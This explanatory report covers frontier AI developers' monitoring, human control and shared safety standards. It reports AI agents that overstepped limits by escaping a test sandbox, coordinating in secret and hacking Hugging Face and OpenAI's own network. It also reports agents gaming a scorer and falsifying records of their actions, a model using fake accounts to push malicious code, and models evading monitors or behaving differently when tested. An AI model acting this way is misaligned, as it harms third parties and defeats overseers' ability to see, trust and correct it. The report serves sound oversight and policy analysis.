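# Monitoring, human control and shared safety standards for frontier AI developers

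## Frontier AI developers, monitoring and the problem of acting alone

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026, three American companies lead the field: OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, Google with Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft also train large models, as do Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3.1 Pro. Since 2023, governments, critics and the developers themselves have proposed ways to monitor these systems, ensure that people can stop them, and hold all the major companies to the same safety rules. The companies also compete for customers. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that Anthropic had priced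 its newest models 20 per cent below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In 2023 a language model was essentially a chat window. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its own safety policy, noted that by early 2026 models could browse the web, write and run code, and take many steps on their own. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a person. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, on METR's original measure, the length of task that leading models could finish doubled every four months. Models do best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked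 models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for employees. Even so, a METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic.

### Seeing, stopping and agreeing

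Monitoring means watching what AI systems do and can do, during training, internal use and public use, so that people can notice problems and act on them. Human control is the continuing ability of authorised people to understand, correct, limit and stop an AI system. A shared safety standard is a safety requirement that several competing developers accept and apply in the same form. For example, rival carmakers all install the same child-seat anchors, so none of them saves money by leaving them out.

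People can correct an AI system's mistakes only if they can see them, so being able to stop a system doesn't help if nobody is monitoring it. Incidents in 2026 with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, made this a practical concern. One of these incidents involved OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Rival developers can trust only the safety promises they can check. If OpenAI promises to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, Google has little reason to do the same unless somebody can look inside OpenAI and confirm it. Such checks exist, but they are still early and awkward. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, using the ordinary programming interface and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR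 had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose where they rested on hidden material. Readers at Google or OpenAI still have to take much of the assessment on METR's word, because the rivalry that makes outside checks useful also led Anthropic to withhold evidence.

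Checking may also get harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A standard that takes effect at a certain level of ability works only if someone can tell when a model has reached that level.

### Two developers, two tables

Suppose developers A and B each have a powerful new model whose safeguards are unfinished. Each can release now or wait for the safeguards. The made-up numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, combining profit, reputation and exposure to a disaster. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

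| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B waits, company A gets 3 points by waiting and 4 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing early. A therefore gains one point by releasing early whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both companies release early and get 2, when they could have had 3 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, since even a company that fully believes its rival's promise gains by breaking its own. Only a penalty or some other form of enforcement changes the choice. A fine of 1.5 points on every early release would reduce the 4 to 2.5 and the 2 to 0.5, making waiting the better choice whatever the other company does. Any fine above 1 works if inspectors catch every early release. Weaker monitoring requires a larger fine,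 which has to exceed 2 if inspectors catch only half of early releases.

Now change what a company earns when both wait, and what it earns by releasing alone.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Releasing alone now brings 3, less than the 4 from waiting together, perhaps because an accident with either model would hurt the whole industry. A company that expects its rival to wait will want to wait too, while a company that expects a release will still release, because 2 is more than 1. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B waiting. A's expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from waiting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from releasing. Waiting is better when *p* is above one half, so A needs only enough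 assurance that B will wait, not the threat of a fine. In the first table, waiting gives 1 + 2*p* and releasing gives 2 + 2*p*, so releasing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*.

This way of comparing the choices comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI. They list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain if everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for a company that doesn't cooperate when others do, and a worse result if no one cooperates. They point out that any change that solves the first kind of problem also solves the second, but not the reverse. They also think tables that show a single round are too pessimistic, because companies interact repeatedly and the fear of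 retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma look more like a stag hunt.

Two of their cautions deserve more attention. The first is that the analysis assumes being first is valuable, though latecomers have done better in many industries. The second is that a price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but one that customers mostly benefit from and that antitrust law exists to protect. Whether the public should want rivals to escape their dilemma therefore depends on what they would stop competing over. The antitrust suit Buist v. Anthropic now raises that question about safety agreements.

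### Which table fits

Researchers dispute this, and their answers depend heavily on what they include in the payoffs. The clearest argument for the first table is in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which treats AI as an arms race between two economies. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Each side's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. A side that pauses for safety while the other continues loses security at once, whereas the harm from a badly controlled system lies in the future, so both sides cut safety to the lowest workable level. But racing is bound to come out ahead in this model, because its measure of security has no term for a disaster that strikes both sides.

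*Against racing to AGI* (2025) attacks the same assumption. It accepts that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that advocates of racing have the payoffs wrong, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too, may bring less than they hope, and makes the opponent more likely to race. If that is right, the payoff of 4 for releasing alone in the first table is too high.

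*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe play earns more in each round whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players also earn more per round than two safe ones, 2 points each against 1, but risk builds up over the race. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each in total, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the accumulated risk. The two strategies break even at a risk of about 13 per cent. The players do better by racing together when the risk is lower than that, and face a dilemma when it is higher.

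*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two competing firms can sustain restraint or a race. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0, a pause, and 1, a full race, while safety work advances at a fixed speed *g* between those extremes. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's capability does not exceed the level that safety work has reached. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The paper summarises the danger of an endless race in one number, the effective hazard. If this is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level cannot sustain permanent restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not. Between these two cutoffs, either can last.

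With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather keep pace with safety together than race. But a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down while its rival races on, against 0.3448 if it races from the outset. The difference is under 2 per cent, which is enough to make slowing down alone the worse choice. Hazards between the two cutoffs produce the same pattern as the second table. At low hazard the firms face no dilemma, because both earn more by racing and neither counts any harm to the public.

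Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest models for a while before release, as real developers do. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival notices. If a firm that chooses safety advances at half of full speed, six months of secret racing gives its rival a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At moderate levels of risk, the firms keep restraining themselves only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten it. This is an outside assessor with lasting access to a developer, similar to an employee's. The model has only two firms, and they cannot speed up safety work. They also know how large the hazard is, which no real company does. A cautious developer and a bold one may therefore see different payoffs in the same rivalry.

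Both tables may also apply, but to different decisions. *GT-HarmBench*, a 2026 test of how AI models handle such dilemmas, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The record since 2023 fits that division fairly well. Companies have shared warnings and published safety plans, which puts them at little disadvantage if a rival does not follow, but promises to stop have fared worse.

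### Earlier attempts, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies signed up later. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, highlighted the commitments' explicit focus on frontier models. The eight commitments included having people attack the models to find faults before release, sharing information about risks, labelling AI-made content, and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft.

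Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored 16 companies on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average was 52 per cent overall and 17 per cent for the security of model weights. The scores cover only what companies disclosed publicly, so a firm with good security that it never described would score badly. Undisclosed security still fails as a common standard, because rivals cannot rely on measures they know nothing about. No binding US rules required the companies to follow through, as Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out.

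The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in the same month, is the industry's own body for safety work. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its task is to identify best practices and standards, support scientific progress and help members share information. It has funded research grants, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement under which companies tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack them, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and the Forum planned to try the arrangement with companies outside its membership. This is the Forum's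 own account, and it gives no figures for how much members shared. The agreement governs only what members may tell each other, under rules meant to satisfy antitrust law, and not what they may build or release.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 went further by asking each company to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). On paper, each company also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu.ai from China, and more had joined by February 2025.

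Twelve developers had published frameworks by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed each one on 65 criteria. The frameworks did not create a common standard, because every company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Companies could also change their approach if they publicly explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive details. Their record on an earlier commitment had already given reason for doubt. Four major developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

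Self-regulation in other industries has worked better when a public authority backed it. Askell and colleagues contrast the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspections are backed by the US nuclear regulator, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had no such backing and a weaker reputation. All three AI efforts were closer to Responsible Care.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, which no other company had to keep. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had tied each capability threshold, a defined level of model ability, to safeguards that had to be in place before work went further. One executive explained in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the reasoning in the first table, with Anthropic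 unwilling to be the company left with 1. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a rather negative first reaction to the change but finds that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. Anthropic had moved some of the harder ones, such as protecting model weights at a high level set by the research institute RAND, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's second reason was that the evidence was unclear. Its models had come close to some thresholds, and no one could tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so the company could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it could not use such ambiguous results to persuade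 other developers and governments to act with it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, still begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix for commitments related to competitors.

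## The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and the monitoring of AI agents

Many of the earlier promises concerned tests that a company would run before it released a model. In July 2026, during one such test of how well several OpenAI models could attack software, agents running on those models got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices.

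### The task and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets software with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant each agent to work alone. It left off many of the safeguards it applies to customers' models to find out what the models could do without them.

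Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's tasks. These were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages in an internal service that all the agents used to fetch software. On 8 July one of them asked for help there, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July there were about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files, by Wijk and colleagues' count. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up on their own tasks to run experiments for what they called the "collective".

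Most of this effort rested on a mistake. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without solving anything, so they could have submitted one and stopped. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it anyway, and went to Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI found that none of this improved their scores. (Words such as "expected" refer here to the reasoning text that the agents wrote as they worked, known as their chain of thought, which is the main evidence about their motives.)

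On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 already active on the message board, more than 90 per cent joined quickly. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised. One agent stopped for that reason, then carried on after taking another agent's post, "GO" with a six-minute deadline, as permission. A few refused and left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. From 13 July agents also turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

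### Warning signs since May

The first message on the shared service appeared on 12 May, during a training run, and the first unintended internet access occurred on 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and caused an outage. Security staff investigated, closed the route the agents had been using, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had solved the problem, but the agents had a new message board two days later. The people who led the July response had not understood what their colleagues had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company's technical report as an admission that it had missed several warning signs and failed to act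 on them.

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an alert about unusual use of credentials finally led OpenAI to the agents. OpenAI's staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company disclosed its part the next day.

People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the incident only after somebody had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. In the timeline it published in August, OpenAI did not mention the FBI but conceded most of the substance, stating that the alert came six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face.

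OpenAI already used AI monitors to catch this sort of behaviour. They read the chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what had happened.

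### Damage and open questions

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. According to Dubach (2026) in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, internal credentials, a database, several server clusters and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, though Dubach cautions that the agents may have been able to make one. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* adds that Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, two of them with read-only access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

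OpenAI was running many separate agents on each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model it had not released. The unreleased model was responsible for most of the attack. Early coverage could make the event seem much smaller than it was. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), for example, described the two models as two agents.

The accounts also emphasize different motives. OpenAI first said the models were looking for the test's solutions, and it still called this a primary driver in its August account. Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The difference matters for prevention because locking away the answers would stop an agent that is looking for them but do little to stop one that is trying to learn how its work will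 be scored.

In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scorer rather than people. But the investigators were relying on the same transcripts and could not rule out that they had missed better forgeries. They also had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they could not question the main model. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information, although the investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. The investigation did not cover the May warnings, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network or the quality of the company's response. The public has only OpenAI's explanation of why the warnings had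 no effect, whereas an evaluator already embedded in the company in May might have been able to offer another.

### Incidents at other developers

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) collects several similar cases, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered one during its own testing.

| Date | Developer | System reached | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
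| May 2026 | OpenAI | RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages | Agents attacked the service; independent researchers discovered this months later |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face, OpenAI's research network and accounts on four other services | Agents took private data and credentials; Hugging Face shipped no altered software |
| July 2026 | Anthropic (model under test at AISI) | People and organisations outside the test | The model submitted malicious code to a software project; AISI found no real-world harm |
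| Reported by November 2026 | Anthropic | Outside servers and a police department | Agents ran commands on the servers and sent the police a false tip |
| Reported in September 2026 | Google | Several companies | Gemini broke out of another firm's test environment and hacked them |

Unlike the OpenAI case, the AISI case did not require the model, Claude Mythos 5, to escape, because AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as was then its normal practice. The task was again to retrieve a flag, this time from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting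 it.

AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming most of its work around the start of October, it tightened limits on internet access, introduced monitoring of tests while they run, and reviewed how it designs them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). So a government body that specialises in these risks had also been running dangerous tests without monitoring them live.

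### Monitoring as an organisational duty

A monitor is of little use if it covers the wrong activity or if its alerts reach people who cannot act on them. A frontier developer needs to cover training runs, evaluations, use by its own staff, and use by customers. Before July, OpenAI protected customer use best. When it later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Evaluations had the weakest protection. This was partly justified, because testers have to remove some restraints to find out the most a model can do. Isolation and monitoring then have to prevent the harm that those restraints would have prevented.

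In August OpenAI began to require chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the rule also covered every other use with tools. OpenAI announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Probes read signals from inside the model, a second model reviews the agent's behaviour, and further automated steps investigate suspicious cases before people respond. During a three-week exercise with deep access to the company, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) had found a number of weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July.

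OpenAI's alerts now go to both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, whoever responds should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Half an hour is still a long time for agents. In July, they were posting an average of nearly 300 messages and files to one another every half hour. OpenAI eventually aims to have severe cases trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

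The company has also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. The July events suggest that restarts deserve at least as much attention as stops. OpenAI's staff responded to the outage, but the company then made the damaging decision to resume testing before anyone had connected the outage with what a different team had seen in May. After the incident, OpenAI went further and paused some of its training.

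Developers still largely choose what they report to the outside world. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, is a voluntary commitment to publish accounts of unexpected or worrying model behaviour, and came with six of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation of their causes. The RubyGems case is a good argument for METR's proposal, because outsiders discovered the attack and a warning in May could have helped rivals running similar tests.

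### Models that are harder to read

All these arrangements assume that a monitor can tell what an agent is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which this is possible. Developers often have one AI model read another's actions, chain of thought, or both. The chain of thought is especially useful because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it.

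In a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews, AISI warned that this kind of oversight could erode. It has since tracked this in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The more a model can do without writing, the less there is for a monitor to read. Newer models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when a tester tells them to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI has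 no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Although AISI tested it with its safeguards switched off, the model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, scored 32 per cent on the same measure. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

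If developers penalise a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to write something more innocent while behaving in the same way. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Its rivals may not be equally careful, particularly if less readable models turn out to be faster or cheaper. O'Keefe and Winter argue that making models more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise them, but at present each company decides for itself whether to follow that principle.

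### What a good test result is worth

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

A hypothetical example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the runs in which it does not think of testing, and never in the others. If it thinks of testing in 96 per cent of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.4 per cent of them. If it thinks of testing in only half of its real work, it will misbehave in 5 per cent of that work, more than twelve times the rate seen in testing. The 96 per cent figure is real, but the others are invented because nobody has published the real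 ones.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of a test affected a real choice, by looking for signs of this inside the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding of such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

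It is uncertain whether tests make a model look better or worse than it is. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. If that was why it attacked them, tests could make a model look worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found reasons to doubt this explanation. The model's arguments that the people were simulated did not hold up, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

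Good test results are harder to interpret than bad ones. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI tested them, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. A regulator or rival cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right. Developers could rely less on tests and more on monitoring models at work, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use. But this makes developers more dependent on monitoring at a time when AISI finds that models are becoming harder to monitor.

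### One company's failure?

One can reasonably argue that the summer's events call for little more than better management at OpenAI. The company gave its agents impossible tasks, ran them with reduced safeguards, left its monitors off and failed to pass on what one team had seen. Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular argued in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* that the test environment should have been physically separate from the public internet. That would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, however the agents behaved. The harm was also modest. The agents were trying to get a better score and often got in one another's way.

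AISI and Google had similar incidents within a few months, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, so the claim that the problem was peculiar to OpenAI is the weakest part of that case. Competent organisations keep making these mistakes, partly because they cannot keep pace with the work. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who are short of time and computing power while the models become harder to measure.

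The limited damage in July is a poor guide to future incidents. At Hugging Face the agents collected credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud services across four regions, and could probably have done far more harm if their goal had required it. People with worse aims will be able to use similar models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. Most of the precautions that would have prevented the July attack were already known, and OpenAI was using several of them elsewhere in the company. That makes them unusually good candidates for a shared safety standard. OpenAI reports, however, that putting them in place has been expensive and has delayed its research, and a rival not bound by such a standard can avoid both the expense and the delay.

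## Anthropic's plan to slow development and admit outside evaluators

On 12 September, less than two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It proposes that the whole industry "pace" AI development, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training new models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

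Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He thinks this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results if nobody restrains it. The second is the July incident, which did little damage, but he believes more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet by hijacking computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

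An open letter called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks a slowdown then would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate, so he expects that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms has the same logic. But the extra time would help only if lessons from today's models also hold for much stronger ones, and by Amodei's own account, researchers would have learned little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023.

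His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, particularly China's. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second step needs the cooperation of Anthropic's rivals, and also government support, because some agreements among competitors are legally difficult. The third step is up to governments.

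This division matches Anthropic's earlier statements about acting alone. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) repeats the company's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. A company that admits evaluators while its rivals refuse gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it may lose its lead if it slows down alone. Amodei's first step is therefore the less risky one for a developer to take first. It also makes the second more feasible, since evaluators could confirm that every party to an agreement was keeping to it.

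### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers usually saw only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. An outsider who tests only the finished model cannot discover that the company left its monitors off during an evaluation.

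Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators examine training processes as well as finished models. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that the evaluators can track the decisions behind a model's training and deployment and speak directly to employees.

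That announcement, on 18 September, named the consulting firm Accenture as the first embedded evaluator. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find faults, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and holding early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six-person team has company equipment and workspace. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

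*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove sensitive information, as it did with most of the key evidence behind METR's November assessment. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers lose most from redactions when the evidence is this ambiguous, because other experts might have interpreted it differently. A trustworthy summary would nearly be enough if the evidence pointed clearly one way.

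On the day of the Accenture announcement, a group of twelve research organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter accepts redactions that protect specific interests such as customers' privacy, intellectual property or public safety, if the company completes them within a limited time. It asks for several evaluators at each company, who should be free to disagree publicly with one another and with the company's staff, and to speak to the board without going through management. It also asks that evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that does not stop when their findings are unwelcome.

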